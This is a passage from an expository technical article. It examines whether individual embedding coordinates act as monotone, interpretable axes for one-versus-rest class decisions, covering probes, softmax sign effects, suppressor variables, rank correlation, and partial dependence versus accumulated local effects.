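# Single embedding coordinates as monotone axes for class decisions

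## Embeddings, coordinates and one-versus-rest decisions

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained neural network, called an encoder, assigns to a text or an image. Items with similar content tend to get similar lists, so a program can search, group and classify them by doing arithmetic on the lists. A one-line message and a forty-page contract get lists of the same length. For text, a last step often averages or otherwise condenses the vectors for individual words into one vector of fixed size (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*).

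Each number in the list is a coordinate. Nobody decides in advance what the 300th of 768 coordinates represents. Some coordinates may still act as axes for a class, meaning that the probability of that class, against all the others, steadily rises or steadily falls as the coordinate increases. Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, report nearly linear axes of this kind in text and image embeddings. If this is right, and if people can interpret the axes, anyone could audit a classifier by reading a few numbers. Such audits would be useful because unlabelled coordinates don't explain an embedding system's outputs, which Opitz and colleagues point out may need justification in sensitive domains, perhaps in a legal setting.

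### Three encoders

ModernBERT is a text encoder that Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. They trained it on 2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) by hiding 30% of the tokens in each passage and having the network predict them. The base version represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and the usual embedding of a whole text is the vector for a special marker placed at its start.

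DINOv2 is an image encoder from Meta that Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained without labels on 142 million images. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights.

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for captions. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained the two so that an image and its own caption have a high dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and mismatched pairs have a low one. Both encoders scale their outputs to length 1, so the squares of the coordinates always add up to 1. This makes it harder to study one coordinate at a time, because two embeddings the encoders produce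 cannot differ in a single coordinate unless only its sign changes.

Khorshidi and colleagues used all three encoders, taking 768 numbers per text from ModernBERT, 1,024 per image from DINOv2 and 1,152 per image–caption pair from SigLIP. They kept the encoders frozen, with their weights unchanged, while fitting classifiers to the output.

### Directions and linear probes

Let x_j denote the jth coordinate of an embedding. A direction is any weighted combination of coordinates, such as 0.6·x_1 + 0.8·x_2, and a coordinate is the special case with only one nonzero weight. ModernBERT's 768 coordinates are therefore a small subset of infinitely many directions, and the claim that a class aligns with one of them, rather than with a direction that combines several, needs evidence.

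Most of what researchers know about the content of embeddings concerns directions. Their standard instrument is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen embeddings. For each class c it computes a class score, also called a logit:

z_c = w_c1·x_1 + w_c2·x_2 + … + w_cd·x_d + b_c

Here d is the number of coordinates, the w's are weights fitted to labelled examples, and b_c is a constant. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, without changing the network itself. They tested the probes on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the photographs. The error fell almost without interruption with depth, reaching 31% for a probe on the last block of layers.

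Low probe error alone does not prove that training encoded the class in the representation. In the same paper, an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

Linear probes on current encoders are very accurate. Oquab and colleagues classified 86.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a probe on the 1,024-coordinate DINOv2 model, though they caution that the classes may not be linearly separable. Retraining all of their largest model, rather than only a probe, added about two points. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% for the DINOv3 encoder and 89.1% for the successor to SigLIP, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues introduced in *SigLIP 2* (2025). Weighted sums of coordinates therefore recover most of what these benchmarks test. But a probe with 1,000 classes and 1,024 coordinates has about a million weights and can spread its evidence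 for a class thinly over all the coordinates, so it can be accurate even if every single coordinate is close to useless on its own.

### From scores to probabilities

A class score can be any number. For a yes-or-no decision, the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 into about 0.95 and a score of −3 into about 0.05. It rises everywhere, so whatever raises the score also raises the probability.

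With several classes the usual choice is the softmax, which divides each class's exponentiated score by the total over all K classes:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

In a softmax, each class's probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so it can fall even when the class's own score rises. If three classes have scores 2, 1 and 0, the first has probability 0.67. If an increase in some coordinate then raises the first score by 1 and the second by 2, the scores become 3, 3 and 0, and the first class's probability drops to 0.49. A statement that a coordinate "increases" a class therefore has to specify whether it refers to the score or to the probability.

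SigLIP shows how much the choice between sigmoids and a softmax can matter. Zhai and colleagues trained it with a separate sigmoid for every image–caption pair, but *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people typically use it with a softmax over the candidate captions to compute class probabilities. Suppose an image scores −2 against "a photo of a cat" and −4 against "a photo of a dog". The sigmoids give 0.12 and 0.02, indicating that neither caption fits. The softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12 because it only compares the two captions with each other.

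### One class against the rest

A one-versus-rest decision determines whether an item belongs to one given class or to any of the others. Rifkin (2006), in *Multiclass Classification*, describes a simple way to classify items using these decisions. For N classes, the method trains N yes-or-no classifiers, each with one class as the positive examples and all the others as the negative ones. It then assigns a new item to the class whose classifier returns the highest value. Rifkin and Klautau (2004) argued in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification* that this method is as accurate as any more elaborate one, provided that the yes-or-no classifiers are well tuned.

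Khorshidi and colleagues use the phrase "one-vs-rest probability" a little differently. They fit all the classes together and take the softmax probability p_c of one class, which leaves 1 − p_c for the rest. The two usages are closer than they look, because a softmax probability is also a sigmoid:

p_c = σ(z_c − log of the sum of exp(z_k) over all other classes k)

The quantity in the brackets is the class's score minus a pooled score for its rivals. A coordinate raises the one-versus-rest probability exactly when it raises this difference. Its effect therefore depends on which classes make up "the rest". Adding or removing a rival class can change the size or direction of the effect, even when the encoder and the item stay the same.

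Researchers often measure how well a score separates a class from the rest with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random member of the class scores above a random non-member. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.5 and 0.1, the member scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the ranks of the scores, according to the lecture slides of the course Introduction to Machine Learning. A single coordinate can therefore serve as the score, with no classifier and no choice of scale. An AUC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9, because it only means that the coordinate is low for members of the class. But a coordinate can have an AUC of 0.5 and still carry a good deal of information, for example when members sit at both extremes and non-members in the middle.

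### A class on the diagonal

An example with two coordinates shows why the choice of axes matters. Suppose the members of a class cluster around the point (1, 1) and all other items cluster around (−1, −1). Both clusters are round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and contain the same number of items. The clusters are separated along the diagonal, so each coordinate captures part of the separation. The best linear probe has the score 2·x_1 + 2·x_2.

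Now turn the whole picture clockwise by 45 degrees. Each item gets two new coordinates:

u = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and v = (x_2 − x_1)/√2

The centre of the class moves from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), and the centre of the rest moves to (−1.41, 0). The first coordinate, u, now holds all the information about the class, so the best probe has the score 2.83·u, with zero weight on the second coordinate, v. For the item (1, 0.5), the old formula gives 2 + 1 = 3. In the new coordinates the item is (1.06, −0.35), and its score is still 2.83 × 1.06 ≈ 3.

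| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 alone (x_2 alone gives the same) | 84% | 0.92 |
| Linear probe on x_1 and x_2 | 92% | 0.98 |
| u alone | 92% | 0.98 |
| v alone | 50% | 0.50 |
| Linear probe on u and v | 92% | 0.98 |

The rotation changed no distance between any two items, and the probe classified the same items correctly. Yet a person who inspects coordinates one at a time would see two moderately good axes before the rotation, and one excellent axis and one uninformative axis after it. A quarter turn of the original embedding in the same direction would move the class centre from (1, 1) to (1, −1), and a high second coordinate would then count against the class.

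Rotating the data doesn't change the probe's predictions. Ng (2004) proved this in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* for logistic regression (a linear score followed by a sigmoid) with an L2 penalty, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If the data and the weights are rotated together, every score stays the same, and so does the sum of the squared weights. The best weights for the rotated data are therefore the old best weights, rotated, and the predictions don't change. However, the coordinates have to keep their scale. People often rescale each coordinate to the same variance before they fit a classifier, and doing this separately before and after a rotation can make the two penalised fits differ.

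Other methods do depend on the axes. Ng lists logistic regression with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero), decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time, and most feature selection procedures. In his experiments with 100 training examples and a single relevant coordinate, the L1 version's error stayed very low even with 1,000 coordinates, while the L2 version's error rapidly approached 50%, the level of guessing. Randomly rotating those data should remove the advantage, because it would spread the relevant direction over all 1,000 coordinates. Methods that pick out single coordinates assume that the class is not spread out in this way, and a linear probe's accuracy cannot show whether that assumption holds.

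### Five premises

The claim that single coordinates are meaningful monotone axes for class decisions bundles together several statements:

1. The coordinate axes are special. Measurements along them come out systematically different from measurements along randomly rotated axes.
2. The probability of the class, against the rest, is monotone in the coordinate: as the coordinate grows, the probability never changes direction.
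3. The sign holds across examples. The coordinate pushes the class the same way for every item, whatever the other coordinates are.
4. The effect is near-linear, and interactions are small, so that a step along the coordinate is worth about the same everywhere and for every item.
5. A person can say what the coordinate stands for.

If a coordinate moves the class score in the same direction for every item, it also moves the average score in that direction, but a monotone average doesn't guarantee that every item's score moves the same way. Suppose a class score is x_1·x_2, where x_2 is 1 for 80% of items and −1 for the other 20%. The average score rises linearly by 0.6 per unit of x_1, while the score falls for 20% of items. An auditor who relied on the average curve would misexplain the decisions for those items and could not detect the error from the curve alone.

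A coordinate's effect can also have a constant sign despite a large interaction. If x_2 ranges from 0.1 to 10 in the same formula, increasing x_1 always raises the score, but a one-unit increase raises it a hundred times more for some items than for others. The auditor then knows the direction of x_1's effect but not its size.

The diagonal example satisfies every property from monotonicity to linearity, both in its original coordinates and after the rotation (trivially for v, which has no effect), so neither set of axes is special. A linear yes-or-no classifier is always monotone in each coordinate, because each coordinate has one fixed weight and the sigmoid always rises. Finding monotone coordinates is therefore informative only if the classifier could have produced non-monotone ones.

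A coordinate can be monotone for a class without having a clear meaning, or the reverse. For example, a coordinate might raise the probability of "dog" smoothly and for every image because it combines fur texture, grass and camera angle, a mixture that has no name. Another coordinate might simply track brightness, but the probability of "dusk" would first rise and then fall along it because dusk images sit in the middle of the brightness range.

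## The sign of a coordinate's effect on a class

People who call a coordinate "positive" for a class may mean any of three things:

- The weight is positive: the classifier multiplies the coordinate by a positive number when it computes the class score.
- The association is positive: members of the class have a higher average value of the coordinate than non-members.
- The effect on the probability is positive: if the coordinate rises and all the others stay the same, the classifier's probability for the class rises.

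The association can be measured from the embeddings and their labels before any classifier is fitted, but the weight and the effect on the probability depend on the particular classifier.

With one coordinate and two classes, all these signs agree. Owen and Roediger (2014), in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, proved that a logistic regression on a single variable has a positive weight exactly when the variable's average is higher for members than for non-members. This holds even when the data have unequal variances, skewed distributions or outliers. The signs can disagree when there are more classes or more coordinates.

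### Logistic classifiers are monotone by construction

If the separate yes-or-no classifiers of the one-versus-rest method are logistic, each computes p = σ(z), where z is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the probability changes along coordinate j at the rate

dp/dx_j = p(1 − p)·w_j

Both p and 1 − p are positive, so this rate has the sign of w_j for every item, whatever the other coordinates are. Only its size varies with p. The rate is 0.25·w_j when p is 0.5 and about 0.01·w_j when p is 0.99.

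Twenty such classifiers on ModernBERT's 768 coordinates would have 15,360 weights, and every nonzero weight would make its coordinate perfectly monotone for its class. The same would happen with shuffled training labels or with random numbers in place of the embeddings, so this monotonicity is not evidence about the embedding. A more informative test would be to refit the classifier on new samples of items and check whether a weight keeps its sign. With shuffled labels, the sign would change about half the time.

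### More than two classes

A softmax behaves differently because every class's probability depends on all the scores. The logarithm of the probability of class c is

log p_c = z_c − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the scores are linear and x_j rises slightly. The first term, z_c, changes at the rate w_cj. The second term changes at the rate Σ_k p_k·w_kj, which is the coordinate's average weight over all the classes, with each class counting in proportion to its current probability. The rate of change of log p_c is the rate of change of p_c divided by p_c, so

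dp_c/dx_j = p_c·(w_cj − Σ_k p_k·w_kj)

As the coordinate increases, a class's probability rises if its weight is above the average weight and falls if it is below, whether the weight is positive or negative. The formula also covers nonlinear classifiers if you replace each weight with the slope of that class's score at the item in question.

Suppose classes A, B and C have weights 2, 1 and 0 on a coordinate x, and nothing else affects their scores.

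| x | A (weight 2) | B (weight 1) | C (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| −1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

B has a positive weight of 1, so its score rises steadily with x. But as x goes from −2 to 2, B's probability rises from 0.117 to 0.333 and then falls back to 0.117. Its probability rises with x only while its weight is above the average weight, where each class is weighted by its probability. At x = −2 that average is only 0.15, because C has most of the probability. By x = 2 most of it has moved to A and the average is 1.85, so B's probability is falling.

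This pattern is general. As x grows, probability moves towards the classes with larger weights, so the average weight rises steadily from the smallest weight to the largest. It passes each weight in between exactly once, and the probability of the class with that weight peaks at that point. Over the whole line, only the classes with the largest and smallest weights have monotone probabilities. In a linear softmax with 20 classes and 20 different weights on a coordinate, the probability is monotone in that coordinate for two classes and rises and then falls for the other eighteen.

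Statisticians who use this model on survey data know the problem well. The course notes *Changes in predicted probabilities for multinomial logit* discuss a question with five possible answers. The coefficient for having a college degree is largest for "to think for oneself" and smallest for "to obey", so graduates must be more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the second. The coefficients alone don't determine the direction for the other three. Rodríguez makes the same point in lecture notes on a model of whether people are at school, at work or at home: a variable that raises the odds of work relative to school can still lower the probability of work if it raises the odds of home relative to school even more. In a fitted example from the statistics forum thread *multinomial logistic regression interpretation method*, the probability that a student from one socioeconomic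 group is in the "general" group rises with the writing score up to about 45 to 47 and then falls, although the coefficient is positive. In models for ordered outcomes, according to *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023), the sign of a coefficient similarly determines the direction only for the highest and lowest levels.

A hump doesn't always show up in data, because its peak may lie outside the coordinate's observed range. The position of the peak also depends on the other coordinates. If an item's other coordinates add 6 to the score of C, B's probability peaks at x = 3 instead of x = 0. At x = 2, a small increase in x then raises B's probability for this item but lowers it for an item without the extra 6. So the sign of the effect on the probability can vary between items even though the scores are purely additive.

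The sign of a single softmax weight is also partly arbitrary. Adding the same number to a coordinate's weight for every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Weights of 2, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C are equivalent to weights of 1, 0 and −1, or of 0, −1 and −2, so B's weight can be positive, zero or negative. For this reason, the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets the weights of one reference class to zero and interprets the others as comparisons with it. An L2 penalty instead resolves the ambiguity by making each coordinate's weights add up to zero over the classes. Comparisons between two named classes don't have this problem, because the ratio p_A/p_B always rises with x if A has the larger weight.

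Class probabilities add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. At x = 2 in the example, A gains 0.129 per unit of x, while B loses 0.100 and C loses 0.029. Any coordinate that has an effect raises the probability of some classes and lowers that of others, so the label "increasing" is meaningful only for a named class. In their summary of the most influential coordinates, Khorshidi and colleagues give directions without classes. They list ModernBERT's coordinate 687 as increasing and coordinate 112 as decreasing for the sentiment of short texts, and the reverse for newsgroup topics. A coordinate that increases the probability of "positive sentiment" decreases that of "negative sentiment" by the same amount, so the direction depends on which class the label refers to. The reversal therefore doesn't establish that the two coordinates changed roles.

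### When coordinates share noise

Even with only two classes, a weight can have the opposite sign to the association. Let s be 1 for members of a class and −1 for everything else. Let n be normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has nothing to do with the class. Two coordinates mix them:

x_1 = s + n and x_2 = n + 0.3·s

Members average 0.3 on x_2 and non-members average −0.3, so x_2 is positively associated with membership. Used alone as a score, x_2 has an AUC of 0.66 and x_1 has one of 0.92. But the noise cancels in x_1 − x_2, which equals 0.7·s and separates the classes without error. The best classifier uses this difference, so it gives x_2 a negative weight.

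Suppose two items both have x_1 = 1.5. One has x_2 = 0.8, so x_1 − x_2 is 0.7 and the item is a member of the class. The other has x_2 = 2.2, so x_1 − x_2 is −0.7 and the item isn't a member. On its own, a high x_2 is weak evidence that an item is in the class, but once x_1 is known, a high x_2 is evidence against membership because it suggests that the noise raised x_1.

The reversal doesn't require perfect cancellation. If each coordinate also has its own independent noise, the best weight on x_2 stays negative until the variance of that noise is about 2.3 times the variance of n.

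Statisticians call this suppression. In its pure form, the suppressor variable (here, x_2 = n) has no association with the class but still improves the classifier. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues against calling such a variable important, because importance should require a statistical dependence between the variable and the outcome. This is a proposal about how to use the word, and someone who only wants to predict the classifier's output could reasonably reject it, but an auditor has to know which meaning an explanation uses.

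Owen and Roediger proved a limit on how far weights and associations can disagree. For overlapping classes and several variables, the vector of weights makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the vector of differences between the class means. Equivalently, multiplying each weight by its coordinate's mean difference and adding the products gives a positive total. In the example, weights of 1 and −1 and mean differences of 2 and 0.6 give 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A positive total requires at least one coordinate with matching signs. This is a weak guarantee for an embedding, since the signs could still differ in the other 767 coordinates of ModernBERT.

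### Weights and patterns

The best-known treatment of this problem comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on signals from many electrodes or small regions of the brain. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) objected to the habit of reading large weights as signs of relevant brain activity. They warned that a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

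In one of their examples, the class means differ on x_1 and are identical on x_2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x_1 and 0.04 for x_2. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving x_2 twice the weight of x_1. The weight on x_2, the uninformative channel, is positive here but would be negative if the noise correlation had the opposite sign.

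Haufe and colleagues distinguish a classifier's weights, which they call a filter, from an activation pattern. A filter describes how to extract the class signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly, and in which direction, the signal appears in each channel. For a classifier with a single output f(x), the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each coordinate and that output:

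a_j ∝ Cov(x_j, f(x))

In the suppression example, f(x) = x_1 − x_2 = 0.7·s. The covariances with f are 0.7 for x_1 and 0.21 for x_2, which matches the 1 to 0.3 ratio in which s enters the two coordinates. The coordinate x_2 has a negative weight but a positive entry in the pattern.

They tested the distinction on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements of 64 channels. A signal related to the class made up 10% of the data, an unrelated distractor 60% and random noise 30%. They then compared the weights and the patterns with the true pattern of the signal:

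| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from the weights | 0.96–0.99 |

All the classifiers put large weights on a group of channels that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights were stable enough across the simulations to pass a test of statistical significance. A weight that is stable under refitting isn't an accident of the sample, but its coordinate may still have no association with the class. Using an L1 penalty to make the classifier sparse leaves fewer weights to inspect, but it can keep a suppressor and drop an informative channel.

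The simple covariance between each channel and the class label did about as well as the patterns. This is expected, because Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is proportional to that covariance for least-squares classifiers. The pattern's sign is therefore the sign of the plain association, which can be computed without training a classifier. Weights and patterns are proportional only if the coordinates are uncorrelated. Khorshidi and colleagues rescaled each coordinate of their ModernBERT and DINOv2 embeddings to the same variance, but this doesn't remove correlations.

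Later work extends the warning to other methods of explanation. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived exact results for a problem with one informative variable and one pure suppressor. The best weight on the suppressor is proportional to −c·s_1/s_2, where c is the correlation of the noise in the two variables and s_1 and s_2 are its standard deviations, so the sign of the weight depends only on the noise. Many popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, also give the suppressor nonzero importance, and its partial dependence curve (the average prediction as one variable changes and the rest stay fixed) has a slope. Patterns correctly give it zero, as do curves of the average prediction among items that actually have each value of the variable. Wilming and colleagues didn't study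 interactions, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats suppressors as a problem for explanations of nonlinear models too.

The negative weight still correctly describes how the classifier's output would change if x_2 were higher and x_1 stayed the same. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that when explanations of this kind involve suppressors, they only help someone who wants to change the model's output, since changing a suppressor has no effect on the real outcome. With embeddings, it may not be possible to change x_2 alone, because editing a text usually moves many coordinates at once. Among the items in the suppression example, those with a higher x_2 have a higher classifier output on average, despite the negative weight, because more of them are members.

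Patterns also have weaknesses. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses the transformation but keeps only the absolute values, on the grounds that class labels, regularisation and correlations between sources can all influence the signs. The dependence on labels is harmless if one states which class is positive. Regularisation and correlations between sources are more serious, since they could make a pattern's sign differ from that of the signal it is supposed to describe. All of this evidence comes from synthetic data and brain recordings, so it shows that weights can mislead but not how often they do so in text or image embeddings. Comparing probe weights with how well each coordinate separates the classes alone would help to settle that.

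### Sign consistency

To test whether a coordinate pushes a class the same way for every item, one can compute the slope at each item and count how often it is positive. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method of this type, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), for directions that represent human concepts. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, it proceeds as follows:

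1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Record the network's internal activations for both sets at some layer, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector for "striped".
3. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the slope of the zebra score along this vector.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the slope is positive.

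Any set of photographs, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and test whether the average share differs from 0.5. The concepts that passed include red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. *E-TCAV* (2026) still computes the same share, with 30 vectors for each concept.

The idea carries over to a single coordinate if its axis takes the place of the concept vector. The sign consistency of coordinate j for class c is then

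the share of items for which dp_c/dx_j > 0

A share of 1 means the coordinate raises the class's probability for every item, and a share of 0 means it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged for every item. In the product example x_1·x_2, where x_2 is 1 for 80% of items and −1 for the rest, the sign consistency of x_1 is 0.8.

Using a fixed axis removes one source of error. A concept vector depends on which examples someone collected. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies this variation, and *α-TCAV* (2026) models the vectors as random quantities. Nobody has to learn the axis of coordinate 300, though the share can still vary with the sample of items and the training of the classifier. The test against 0.5 needs replacing, however, because in a separately trained logistic classifier every direction with a nonzero slope has a share of exactly 0 or 1, so even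 a random direction would be as far from 0.5 as possible.

The definition above also differs from TCAV in using the slope of the class probability, which is safer for one-versus-rest decisions. TCAV uses the slope of the class score, as *CEBaB* (2022) notes, and with a softmax this can change the answer completely. In the example with classes A, B and C, the slope of B's score is positive for all four items at x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, so its share is 1. The slope of B's probability is positive for only two of them, so its share is 0.5. Subtracting 1.5 from all three weights would change B's weight to −0.5 and the share for the score to 0, without changing any probability.

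The share also depends on which items one counts. TCAV counts only members of the class, but a one-versus-rest decision also applies to non-members. If the items with x_2 = −1 in the product example were all non-members, the share among members would be 1 despite the reversals among non-members.

The share ignores the size of the slopes, so it can differ in direction from the average effect. If the slope is 0.1 for 90% of items and −10 for the other 10%, the share is 0.9 but the average slope is −0.91. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include the size, and *CEBaB* uses the slope itself. Reporting the average slope alongside the share would reveal cases like this one.

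Finally, slopes describe only small steps. The function 1/x has a negative slope everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined, so its sign consistency is 0, a perfect score. Yet its value rises from −1 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, because it jumps upwards at zero. This matters for symbolic classifiers because the formulas of Khorshidi and colleagues contain divisions by coordinates. An auditor of such formulas also has to compare predictions across larger steps.

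## Testing monotonicity with rank correlation

Slopes show how a coordinate affects one item at a time. To sum up a coordinate's behaviour in one number, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It replaces every value with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6·Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d_i is the difference between item i's two ranks.

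Suppose five items have values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 3.0 on a coordinate, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the coordinate and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on the probability. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Changing the last value from 3.0 to 300 would leave ρ at 0.9, because the order stays the same. ρ would be 1 if the probability rose at every step and −1 if it fell at every step.

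One can compute ρ between a coordinate and the class labels of individual items, or between positions along the coordinate and the height of an effect curve, which shows the classifier's average behaviour at each position. Khorshidi and colleagues use the curve. The two results are not comparable, because a ρ of 0.35 can be close to the maximum for labels, while 0.95 can be unremarkable for a curve.

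### A coordinate and the class label

A class label has only two values, so most items are tied. Tied items usually get the average of the ranks they occupy. If π is the share of items in the class and we divide all ranks by the number of items so that they run from 0 to 1, then all non-members have the rank (1 − π)/2 and all members have the rank 1 − π/2. These two ranks always differ by 1/2, so the standard deviation of the label's ranks is √(π(1 − π))/2. The coordinate's ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√12.

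The covariance follows from the AUC. An item's rank on the coordinate is the share of items below it. On average, a member lies above half of the members and above a fraction AUC of the non-members, so its average rank is π/2 + (1 − π)·AUC. For a non-member the average is (1 − π)/2 + π·(1 − AUC). The difference between the two is AUC − 1/2, which makes the covariance of the two sets of ranks π(1 − π)·(AUC − 1/2)/2. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

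ρ = (2·AUC − 1)·√(3π(1 − π))

So even a perfect coordinate, which places every member above every non-member, has a ρ below 1. The last column of the table uses the AUC of 0.92 that x_1 had in the diagonal example.

| Share of the class | ρ of a perfect coordinate | ρ when the AUC is 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.32 |

With twenty classes of equal size, each contains 5% of the examples, so a ρ of 0.32 would indicate a very good coordinate. With two equal classes, the same ρ would correspond to an AUC of only 0.68.

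Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, attribute this ceiling to the symmetry of ρ. A perfect coordinate determines the label but not the reverse, and a symmetric measure must give both directions the same value. They propose dividing the covariance by the variance of the label's ranks alone. For a two-valued label, the result is exactly 2·AUC − 1, regardless of how common the class is, so the AUC is the simplest measure to report for a one-versus-rest decision.

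Correlating the coordinate with the classifier's predicted probability, which has few ties, removes the ceiling. Walz and colleagues show that (ρ + 1)/2 is then a weighted average of AUCs, one for each cut-off that divides the items into high and low probability. Cut-offs near the median get the most weight. For example, a ρ of 0.8 corresponds to a weighted average AUC of 0.9.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

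Correlations over individual items include the variation that all the other coordinates cause. Effect curves average this variation out. The older of the two common types is the partial dependence curve (PDP), which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced. For coordinate j, one computes it as follows:

1. Choose a value v.
2. Set x_j to v in every item and leave the other coordinates as they are.
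3. Compute the class probability f for each altered item, and take the average.
4. Repeat with other values of v.

As a formula:

PDP_j(v) = (1/n)·Σ_i f(v, other coordinates of item i)

Some of the altered items may not resemble anything in the data. If two coordinates nearly always rise together, step 2 will pair a high value of one with low values of the other. SigLIP's raw output is an extreme case. It always has length 1, so changing the size of a single coordinate gives a vector that the encoder cannot produce.

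Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to reduce this problem. Jingyu Zhu is a co-author of the version published in 2020. The method moves each item only a short distance:

1. Divide the coordinate's range into K intervals with edges z_0, z_1, …, z_K, usually so that each interval contains the same number of items.
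2. For each item in interval k, compute the class probability with x_j at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

If n_k is the number of items in interval k, the height of the curve at edge z_m is

ALE_j(z_m) = Σ_{k=1…m} (1/n_k)·Σ_{i in interval k} [f(z_k, others_i) − f(z_{k−1}, others_i)] − constant

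In one of Apley's tests, 200 points lie close to the line x_2 = x_1, and the outcome is x_1 + x_2². He fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. The PDP was far too high around x_1 = 0.2 because it included the tree's predictions for points with a low x_1 and a high x_2, where there were no data. The ALE curves were close to the true line and the true parabola. He then fitted small neural networks to 50 new datasets with some noise. The ALE curves were accurate every time, but many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE with 20 intervals also needs only a tenth as many evaluations of the classifier as a PDP with 20 points.

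A simpler curve shows the average prediction among items whose x_j is actually near v. In Wilming and colleagues' work, this curve correctly gave suppressors no importance. Apley considers it of little use for finding a coordinate's own effect because it also includes the effects of every correlated coordinate. The two judgements concern different questions, since the curve describes the association between the coordinate and the output rather than how the classifier uses the coordinate.

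### When the two curves disagree

Let f = x_1·x_2, where x_2 always equals x_1 and both have a mean of zero. The PDP at v is the average of v·x_2, which is zero for every v, so the curve is flat. ALE instead averages the local slope of f along x_1, which is x_2. Among items with x_1 near z, x_2 is also near z, so the average slope is z. Adding up these slopes gives z²/2 minus a constant, a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at z = 0.

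Both curves are correct. If x_1 changes by the same amount in all items, the increases and decreases in f cancel out. But a small increase in x_1 raises f for items where x_1 is positive and lowers it for items where x_1 is negative. Apley discusses the same function for normally distributed coordinates with correlation r. By the definition, the ALE curve is then r·(x_1² − 1)/2 (the 2016 version omits the factor of one half), so it flattens as the correlation weakens. He calls the choice between the curves largely academic in such cases, because nobody should interpret a single coordinate's curve on its own when the interaction is strong.

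The example also shows that ρ can give a perfect score to a coordinate with no average effect. In a real sample, the mean of x_2 is almost never exactly zero. If it is 0.01, the PDP is 0.01·v, a rising line with a ρ of 1, and if it is −0.01, the line falls and ρ is −1. The sign therefore depends on which items are in the sample.

The curves can't disagree in this way if the model is additive, meaning that f is a sum of separate functions of the coordinates:

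f = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_d(x_d)

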